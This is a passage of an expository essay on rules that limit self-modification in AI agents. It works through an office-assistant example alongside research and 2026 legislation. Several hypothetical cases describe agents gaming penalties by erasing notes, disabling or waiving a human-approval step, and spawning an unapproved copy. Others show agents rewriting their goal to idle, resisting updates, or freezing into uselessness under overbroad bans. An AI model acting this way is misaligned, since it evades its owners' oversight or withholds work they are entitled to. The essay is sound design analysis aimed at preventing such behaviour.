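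Nonblocking also guarantees only that the assistant *can* finish. An assistant that is allowed to book meetings but never does is nonblocking and still useless. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) describes liveness as a stronger form of nonblocking. Ramadge and Wonham's original supervisors could only disable events, while the 2024 procedure can also force some. If an assistant is idle because a penalty makes every action unattractive, a supervisor that only disables events can't make it act.

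### Point by point

The two failures have the same logical form, a safety requirement with no compatible requirement to do the work. Their differences affect how a designer would repair them.

| | Literal ban on self-modification | Impact measure |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The agent | The world |
| How it scores a change | Forbidden or allowed | By size |
| What the designer can adjust | The definition | The definition, the baseline and the penalty weight |
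| Whether "do nothing" gives a clear baseline | Often not, because a waiting agent changes too | Usually, though it may be a bad one |
| Whether inaction is safe | Depends on the job, and the ban does not measure it | Depends on the job, and the baseline can hide the harm |

The two rules differ less sharply in what they protect than it seems, because an agent is part of the world. Turner's AUP is close to a rule about the agent, because it measures what the agent could achieve. It would penalise an upgrade that made the assistant better at everything, but would barely penalise a note about Priya's afternoons. However, AUP scores each goal as if the agent were going to pursue it, so the assistant could rewrite its own goal and still look just as capable. An impact measure that detects gains in an agent's power can therefore miss a change in its goal.

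If an impact penalty makes an agent inert, the designer can lower the penalty's weight, though this is risky. The literal ban has no weight, so its designer can only change what counts as self-modification, one exemption at a time. But as long as the ban permits the null action, no reward, however large, can lead the agent to make a forbidden change.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI was never switched on. This works for the air pressure in Dhaka, which exists either way, but not for the assistant's memory, because that world has no running assistant to compare. If the designer instead compares the assistant with how it would be after waiting, the baseline itself keeps changing as the waiting assistant logs messages and its clock runs.

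An impact measure and a ban on self-modification can both allow a car to stop steering. With a better baseline, the impact measure will at least count the resulting crash, but the ban covers a crash only if it damages the car's computer.

### Which repairs carry over

The two failures have the same form, so a designer might reuse the repairs that researchers found for impact measures, and some of them work well. Grading changes by how much they matter got the office assistant to do its job. Asking people about large changes should also help, as long as only some changes count as large.

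Measuring *lost options* may work better for software than for warehouses. A robot can't put every air molecule back, but engineers can save a copy of the assistant's weights and files each night and restore them exactly. A rule could then treat writing a note as a minor change because someone can delete it, and destroying the only backup as a serious one. The measure would have to be the owner's ability to undo the change, because an assistant with a new goal may be able to restore the old one but have no reason to. Undoing a change late also doesn't remove its effects, as with the agent that relearned a deleted rule from records of its own mistakes.

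Averaging over chance works poorly for the assistant. It helps the robot in the courtyard because the effect of one walk disappears among countless other disturbances, but a note in the assistant's memory is meant to have a lasting effect. An assistant that reads "Priya prefers afternoons" will keep offering her afternoons however much else varies. Averaging might still remove the effect of a different clock reading or a slightly longer log, which would at least let the assistant wait without breaking the rule.

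The offsetting problem also carries over, and it can look like good behaviour. If the designer penalises the distance between the assistant's present state and its state at nine o'clock, the assistant does best to learn what it needs, book the meetings and erase its notes before anyone measures the distance. Erasing the notes limits lasting changes, but the assistant has to ask Priya for her preferences again the next day. An assistant could likewise switch off its approval step, invite outsiders and then switch the step back on.

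Exempting the desired result is harder with a ban on self-modification. Armstrong and Levinstein could leave the content of an AI's message out of the calculation because they knew which message channel they meant. The changes an owner wants in an assistant arrive through the same files and context as the ones the owner fears, so exempting a channel would exempt both.

### Robots that freeze and people who shouldn't move

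Robots that move through crowds fail in the same way. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, named the *freezing robot problem*, in which the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. As *L2B* (2020) describes it, the robot then stops or makes needless detours. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes this partly to cautious predictions of where each person might go, which together cover every route. Even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem, because people make room for one another and the robot also needs to model that cooperation.

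*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated arena three metres square. It tested ORCA, a standard method that calculates collision-free movements from geometry, and gave it everyone's exact position and speed. With 11 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 95.2% of runs; with 21, the figure was 74.8%. That drop includes both collisions and runs that ended before the robot arrived, but the robot also spent a larger share of its time frozen. A controller that Zhang and colleagues trained managed 86.4% with 21 pedestrians and was frozen less than 1% of the time, so the robot did not have to stop to be safe. Researchers in this field count freezing separately from collisions. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* counts time below a low speed, *HiCrowd* (2026) counts time at zero speed, and *TASC* (2026) uses the share of runs that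 time out, which it calls the standard proxy. An owner who counts both violations and missing meetings is likewise measuring the two failures separately.

Philosophers have found a similar problem in rules for people. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll them, you gain a dollar and either save or kill a stranger, depending on the result. Most people who believe in a strong prohibition on doing harm would say you should not roll. But driving to the supermarket is similar. It briefly delays other drivers, which changes when some of them conceive children and therefore which children exist. Those children grow up to cause some deaths and prevent others, and you have no idea which. If causing harm is worse than allowing it, and if harms count for more than benefits of the same size, it seems you should do as little as possible.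 MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the usual form of the prohibition.

In the main published reply, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) narrows the prohibition. Unruh holds that when an action does not raise anyone's risk of harm, judged beforehand, the reason against causing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The trip to the supermarket is then fine, since nobody can be identified in advance as more likely to be harmed by it. This resembles the averaging repair for the robot in the courtyard, and it seems a natural way to distinguish driving to the shop from driving at a pedestrian. MacAskill and Mogensen had already objected to a related idea with the case of an automated ambulance that will run over one pedestrian if that saves several patients. They think buying the ambulance would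 be wrong, even though it could improve everyone's prospects beforehand.

MacAskill and Mogensen propose avoiding this paralysis by devoting one's life to improving the far future, so that the unforeseeable effects are no longer the only long-term ones that count. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, objects that this would not help, because by the same reasoning any action that makes a long human future more likely is almost certainly forbidden. Even sitting still may violate the prohibition on harm. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss someone whom an earthquake throws on top of another person, and who suffocates that person by not moving. They are "not totally confident" that their argument favours immobility, so this prohibition also leaves it unclear whether waiting complies.

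### When freedom to self-modify leads to idling

An agent can also become inert because nothing stops it from modifying itself. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, illustrates this with a sliding-block puzzle, in which an agent has to put eight numbered tiles in order on a three-by-three grid. After n moves, the agent's utility is

100 − n if the tiles are in order, and −n otherwise.

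From the starting position in the example, the shortest solution takes two moves and scores 98. Menezes then adds the option of replacing the utility function with one that always returns infinity. No solution to the puzzle can score higher, so the agent takes that option and leaves the tiles where they are.

Menezes concludes that any superintelligent system that people design, rather than one that evolves, will eventually find a way to do this and become inert. Protecting the utility function would only delay that outcome, because a superintelligence could by definition defeat protections that people devised. Menezes argues that better protection makes such a system more dangerous, because it gives the system more time to start an evolutionary process whose products would want to survive.

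The argument does not fully support its title. It holds for Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, but their realistic agent would predict that the tiles would stay out of order, and would solve the puzzle. Even a hedonistic agent would not necessarily idle. Once every outcome is worth infinity, all actions tie, and the agent's next action depends on how its program breaks ties. It might do nothing or keep sliding tiles at random.

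Still, the two failures can look the same from outside. If the office assistant has booked nothing all week, it may be obeying the literal ban, or it may have rewritten its goal so that an empty calendar counts as a perfect week. Priya has no meeting in either case. The owner can compare the assistant's stored goal with an earlier saved version, if the goal is written down, or lift the ban on a test copy and send it a request. The copy should start booking if the ban was the cause, unless earlier refusals in its context interfere, but it will probably stay idle if its goal has changed.

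The two failures need opposite fixes. An assistant stopped by the ban needs a narrower rule, whereas one that has rewritten its goal needed a rule to prevent the rewrite. An owner who assumes that every idle assistant is over-restricted, and removes all its restrictions, may remove the one that was protecting its goal.

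## Narrower rules that leave room for learning and action

An owner who finds the literal ban unworkable but still wants some restrictions needs a narrower rule. To judge such a rule, it helps to ask whether the assistant can still learn and act under it, and which of the feared changes it allows again.

The owner wants a rule that forbids every change they fear and none that the assistant has to make to do its work. This would be easy if someone could list every change in advance. But a rule has to describe changes by kind, and one kind can include both necessary and feared changes. For example, "writing to the notes file" covers both the note about Priya's afternoons, which the assistant needs, and the note that outsiders no longer need approval, which the owner fears. A rule that treats all notes alike will therefore either block necessary work or allow a change the owner fears. A better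 rule has to describe changes in a way that distinguishes between the two notes.

### Protecting named parts

The simplest narrower rule lists the parts that an AI system must leave alone. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in the US Congress, announced a bill along these lines, the Human Control Over AI Act. He gave a summary to the broadcaster CNBC, and other outlets relied on CNBC's report. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve" and any model that alters its core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Developers could resume such work only once federal safeguards are in place and an agency has approved it.

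The list of parts does well on the first question. The office assistant could read its mail, book meetings, take notes and save its calendar script, because none of this touches its objectives or controls. At 9:55, it could not switch off the setting that makes it ask a human before inviting outsiders, as long as that setting counts as a containment control.

The list does less well on the second question. The note that waives approval makes the setting useless but leaves it switched on. A second assistant without the approval step has separate controls, so the first assistant hasn't changed its own. False corrections in the training log might shift the assistant's objectives, but nobody could tell when that happened, because the objectives are partly stored somewhere in the weights.

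The words "recursively self-improve" are harder to apply. People usually use them for AI that builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. In a television interview reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna explained the term as "AI that can train itself" and said that nobody could build it yet. He presumably had in mind something much more powerful than the button learner, but the button learner trains itself, as does a model that takes a gradient step after each chunk of a document. Common Dreams describes the planned ban as covering AI that can improve itself *and* modify its objectives without human input. That wording would allow a system that improved itself but kept its objectives, which Stan's wording would forbid.

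Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a separate bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the same month. According to an opinion piece, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and instead lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

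When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies have today. Reason opposes the bill, but its conclusion follows if the sponsors' description is accurate. The sponsors may not mind, since they also want to pause advanced AI development.

This bill applies to what a system *can* do, so it covers a model that can automate research even while the model is switched off. If the office assistant runs on such a model, its owner would break the law by possessing it, even if the assistant only ever booked meetings.

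The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version of the pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems until a new federal department has staff and safety rules. This imposes the rule "never be modified" on companies instead of on the AI, which avoids giving the AI a reason to resist repair. An assistant on a covered model would lose its nightly training run, but it could probably keep its notes, unless "modify" includes files stored alongside the model.

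At the other extreme, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have NIST, the US standards agency, track how far AI contributes to building AI, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill forbids nothing, so it leaves all learning and action possible but prevents no change by itself. Whoever writes a prohibition later will need a way to measure self-improvement, and the monitoring might supply one.

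### Asking for permission

A rule can also allow any kind of change, provided a human agrees to it. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, took this approach in Beijing in March 2024. One of its "red lines" is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The same limit applies to building new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

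That extension covers the second assistant, which a list of protected parts misses. It also requires more than consent, because "assistance" means that a human has to take part. But "improve itself" is nearly as vague as "modify itself". The note about Priya makes the assistant better at its job, so on a literal reading a human would have to approve the note and help write it.

Suppose the assistant asks before every lasting change. In its hour of work, it would ask about the booking, the promise, the note, the script and the logged correction. An owner who answers each time is doing much of the secretary's job, and if the owner is in a meeting, the assistant has to wait until it ends. An owner who approves forty harmless notes in a morning will probably approve the forty-first without reading it, and that may be the note about outsiders.

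Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. One of its rules for keeping AI under human oversight is that Claude should not influence its own training or values in ways that the people it answers to would not approve. An assistant following such a rule can record Priya's preference without asking, since any owner would want it recorded, but it should know that its owner would object to the waiver. The rule distinguishes the two notes by what the owner would think of them, which exemptions based on how a change happens could not do.

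However, the rule works only as well as the model's judgement. A monitor can check whether a file has changed, but it can't easily check whether the model correctly predicted what its owner would say. The models that booked a forbidden flight under pressure also had reasons why an exception was acceptable.

Permission can also be too broad. MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md file contained an invitation for the agent to edit it. If the agent rewrote its own personality, it did so with its operator's explicit approval. Any rule that required only a human's agreement would have allowed those edits, including any that nobody foresaw. It also matters which human agrees, because Priya would happily authorise the assistant to stop asking about her outside guests.

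### Approving a plan of changes in advance

Regulators of ordinary products have faced a smaller version of this problem. They test a product before it goes on sale, but a product that keeps learning may no longer be the one they tested. Freezing the product would keep the test valid but stop the product from improving, while approving every update could take longer than making it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines AI systems in a way that allows for systems that adapt after deployment. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, a provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and do so again after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

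The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medical devices with a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan contains a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application. For example, a company might retrain its scan-reading software on images from more hospitals, as long as each new version meets the accuracy targets in the protocol.

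The office assistant's owner could write such a plan. It might allow the assistant to keep notes on people's preferred times and the state of the rooms, and to train each night on colleagues' corrections. Each morning a separate program would give the newly trained version 200 test requests, 50 of them involving outsiders. If the new version failed to ask a human about even one of those 50, the program would restore the previous version. The owner would approve each type of change once, and the tests would be used to check each individual change.

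The table compares this plan with the two earlier kinds of rule. In the first column, the approval setting counts as a containment control.

| Change | Objectives, containment and shutdown controls are off limits | The assistant asks before each lasting change to itself | The assistant follows the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noting that Priya prefers afternoons | Allowed | Waits for a human | Allowed |
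| Saving the calendar script | Allowed | Waits for a human | Forbidden until someone adds scripts to the plan |
| Nightly training on corrections | Allowed | Waits for a human | Allowed if the new version passes |
| Switching off the approval setting | Forbidden | Waits for a human | Forbidden |
| Noting that outsiders no longer need approval | Allowed | Waits for a human | Forbidden |
| Setting up a second assistant without the approval step | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |

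Of the three, only the plan treats the two notes differently without involving a human, because it specifies what a note may be about. The separation isn't perfect, since "Priya prefers that we don't ask about her guests" is a note about a preference, and something has to read it to see the problem. The fifty test requests may not reveal the problem either if the assistant handles them in a fresh session without its notes file.

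The plan also forbids useful changes that nobody thought of, such as the script. Here the result is an afternoon's inconvenience and an amendment. The loss would be greater with an agent whose value lies in finding improvements its owner could not have predicted. Regulators can accept this limit for a device that reads scans because, unlike a general assistant, it has one job and a fairly clear measure of success.

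### Keeping the algorithm fixed and understood

The KANSI proposal focuses more on whether people still understand the system than on files and approvals. Arbital describes it as both a scenario and a class of designs. In the scenario, the first AI powerful enough to change the course of events runs on algorithms that people understand. Its advantage comes from something like a very large computing cluster, not from improving itself, and people constantly monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. Many safety problems would then become much simpler, because people would be studying the same system that was running.

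A KANSI system could learn, because gradient descent could change its weights, and it could also take notes and act. The proposal therefore does better on the first question than any ban on changing weights. The system's developers give up whatever capability they could have gained through self-improvement. Arbital says that nobody knows how large this loss is, or whether a KANSI system could be first to any important level of capability. This is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI risk, did not limit its attention to such designs.

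Those gains may be large. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Helping people build AI is a weaker form of self-improvement than an AI redesigning itself, but a company that gave up both would quickly fall behind.

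Arbital also explains why intending to build a KANSI system doesn't guarantee getting one. People can't rewrite the part of their brain that does arithmetic, but they weren't satisfied with how it worked, so they built calculators from scratch. An AI with a large gap between how it thinks and how it would prefer to think might do the same. Its algorithm would stay fixed while more and more of its thinking happened in tools that nobody had examined.

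A ban on building tools would block this route, but it would also forbid the assistant's calendar script. Arbital suggests constant supervision, while noting that some cases might slip through. The better remedy would be to narrow the gap between how the agent thinks and how it would prefer to think, since an agent that is content with its own thinking has less reason to build tools that get around it. Arbital gives this as a reason to study how such agents regard their own thinking, even for people who only want to build systems that don't modify themselves.

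In the discussion below the page, one commenter rejects self-modification as a separate category, seeing no meaningful distinction between it and AI systems designing AI systems. The commenter argues that developers already use powerful software to build AI, and that this software will keep improving until human help adds nothing. How easy the result is to control depends on whether the tools increase or reduce human understanding. On this view, the danger is that AI might become very good at designing AI before it becomes good at making AI safe. This would be just as dangerous if the designing system and the designed system were otherwise unrelated.

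The commenter rejects the defence that an AI might start to design new systems without anyone asking. If an AI is doing things its developers don't want, they have already lost control of it, and a rule about self-modification comes too late. The commenter can see the distinction mattering only if AI can improve extremely fast, because a small failure inside a cautious project might then produce a rival system that outgrows the project before anyone can react.

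The reply, which defends Yudkowsky's position, accepts that this is one of the worrying scenarios. It adds that when AI creates AI, the gain in capability brings no gain in control. Its example is Eurisko, a program written by Douglas Lenat around 1980 that could revise some of its own rules of thumb. Eurisko improved itself somewhat, but Lenat had to solve any control problems. The reply therefore values KANSI for the situation where a well-funded organisation can do without AI-designed algorithms that would make important parts of its system very hard to understand.

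The first commenter was not convinced. Researchers can often test whether an AI design works by running it, whereas testing whether it does what people want may require asking people, which is slow. That would explain why AI might help less with safety, but it would not show that AI will help "not at all". If safety is simply the harder problem, AI would speed up both kinds of work without changing which one is ahead.

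The objection is strong against any rule that depends on the word "self". When a company's model writes the training code for the company's next model, the danger is the same whether or not the two models count as the same agent. But the objection doesn't apply to the part of KANSI about understanding. An owner can ask whether people still know how a system works without deciding whether the system changed itself, though for a language model's weights the answer is already mostly no.

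### Removing the motive

None of these rules removes any reasons the agent has for changing itself, and a capable agent may find a way around them. Everitt and colleagues argue that it would be hard to keep a highly intelligent agent from discovering ways to self-modify, and that an agent that doesn't want to is a more robust solution. Their central result, Theorem 16, describes such an agent, called the realistic agent, which judges changes to itself by its present goal.

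The theorem concerns an agent whose first policy, π₁, is the best one available by this standard. Let πₜ be whichever policy is in charge at step t, after any changes the agent has made. Then for every history h that the agent actually reaches,

Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h)).

Q(h, a) is the utility the agent expects, as measured by its original goal, from taking action a after history h. The equation means that the agent's current choice is always exactly as good as the choice its first policy would have made.

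Suppose that after some reachable history the new policy did worse than the first one would have. The agent could then have improved on its original plan by keeping its first policy until that point. Because the agent predicts its own changes correctly and gives every possible observation some probability, its initial calculation would have included the loss. The original plan would therefore not have been the best, which contradicts the assumption.

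Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one best policy never modifies itself, which left open what an agent with a different best policy would do. Theorem 16 covers every best policy. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, but the result still applies to real agents, which have fewer opportunities.

The proof assumes that the utility function never refers to modifications, so it needs no penalty for self-modification. The agent can therefore learn, act and replace its code with a faster version, and its designers never have to specify which changes are harmless. On the first question, this approach does better than any prohibition.

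But the theorem protects only what the original goal includes. Suppose the office assistant's goal is based on the meetings it arranges and doesn't include asking about outsiders. Switching off the approval setting saves time, so the change is an improvement by its present goal. A realistic agent will make the change, even though its goal of arranging meetings stays the same. An owner who wants the safeguard to survive has to include it in the goal, which means specifying exactly what the safeguard is, as a rule-writer would also have to do.

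The theorem also needs the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek and colleagues ask what happens when it is slightly careless and accepts any action whose expected value is within some small amount ε of the best. Their agents receive up to 1 point per step and *discount* the future, so that a point one step later is worth γ times as much as a point now, where γ is less than 1. By step t, the most that self-modification can have cost such an agent, measured in the value it could still obtain from then on, is the smaller of

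ε / γᵗ⁻¹ and 1 / (1 − γ).

The second number is the most future reward an agent can ever expect, which is 10 points when γ = 0.9. If the agent tolerates an error of 0.01, the greatest possible loss grows as follows.

| Step | Greatest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

The cause is discounting. A change that ruins the agent completely from step 67 onwards destroys 10 points, but at step 1 those points are worth only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or a little under 0.01. The agent doesn't reliably avoid losses that small, so it may accept the change. An agent that discounts the future more heavily can lose everything sooner, by step 9 if γ = 0.5.

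Other flaws are less dangerous in this respect. Tětek and colleagues also study agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong values, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount rate. Such an agent can do badly from the start, but being able to modify itself doesn't make it worse over time, because it never makes a change that it judges to be bad. For example, with γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01 in its values, it can lose at most 0.2 points at any step.

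These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every careless agent to deteriorate like this. The cases also leave out any way for people to correct the agent, and an owner who checks the assistant each evening might catch the damage early. Still, every real system chooses imperfectly, so the guarantee in Theorem 16 doesn't apply to the systems an owner can buy.

A realistic agent with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction. Rubi Hudson's *The Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to remove that reason. An agent is *corrigible* if its goal gives it no incentive to avoid being updated or shut down. Hudson's method turns a goal into a corrigible version by changing the reward the agent gets for accepting an update. The agent first predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent the update at no cost, and it receives that predicted amount if it lets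 the update happen.

In a simplified example, the office assistant expects 20 points if it keeps its present goal and 12, measured by that same goal, if the company gives it a new one. Normally it would put up to 8 points' worth of effort into blocking the replacement. After the transformation, it receives 20 points for accepting. Blocking with 1 point's worth of effort would leave it with 19, so it has no reason to resist. It also has no reason to seek the update, which matters because an agent that gains from being corrected might misbehave to be corrected.

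Hudson reports that the transformation doesn't reduce performance for any goal that can be made corrigible. It can also be extended to make an agent's successors corrigible and to keep the agent from deliberately changing its own goal. In two gridworld experiments, agents learned the transformed goals and behaved as intended. These results are encouraging, but a gridworld has few ways to block an update, and designers can't yet write an exact goal into a language model. The transformation also doesn't depend on what the update contains, so an assistant that accepts any correction through the proper channel will accept a malicious one from whoever controls that channel. The owner therefore has to protect the channel as well.

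### Limiting size

The last kind of rule limits how large a system can become, but not how often it can change itself. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a *two-gate* rule. A change must pass a validation gate, which requires it to improve the system's results by more than a fixed margin on data set aside for testing. It must also pass a capacity gate, which limits how rich the set of possible answers can become for the amount of data available.

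The second gate uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the system could sort into two groups in every possible way. For the program that classifies numbers with a polynomial, the VC dimension is the polynomial's degree plus one. A straight line, a polynomial of degree 1, can sort any two numbers in every possible way, but not three, because it can't separate the middle number from both ends. A polynomial of degree 4 can sort five numbers in all 32 possible ways.

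Size matters to learning because, with only five examples, the program can use a polynomial of degree 4 to fit them perfectly even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A perfect fit then provides no evidence that it will classify the next number correctly. A self-improving system can gradually reach the same position by adding capacity whenever this raises its score. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that learning remains reliable, whatever the data look like, exactly when there is some limit on the capacity that the system can reach. In their simulations, systems with both gates kept their ability to generalise, while those that accepted every apparent improvement lost it.

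Suppose the gate allows one unit of capacity for every 20 examples. With 100 examples the program may go up to degree 4, and with 200 up to degree 9. It can adjust its coefficients freely within the limit, and the limit rises as it gathers data. This rule leaves more room for learning than a ban on changing weights and stops only the growth that would make learning unreliable.

The two-gate rule was not designed to stop the changes that owners of assistants usually fear. For example, an assistant that switches off its approval setting passes the second gate because it has gained no capacity. If the tests count only how many meetings it books, it probably passes the first gate too, because it no longer has to wait for approval.
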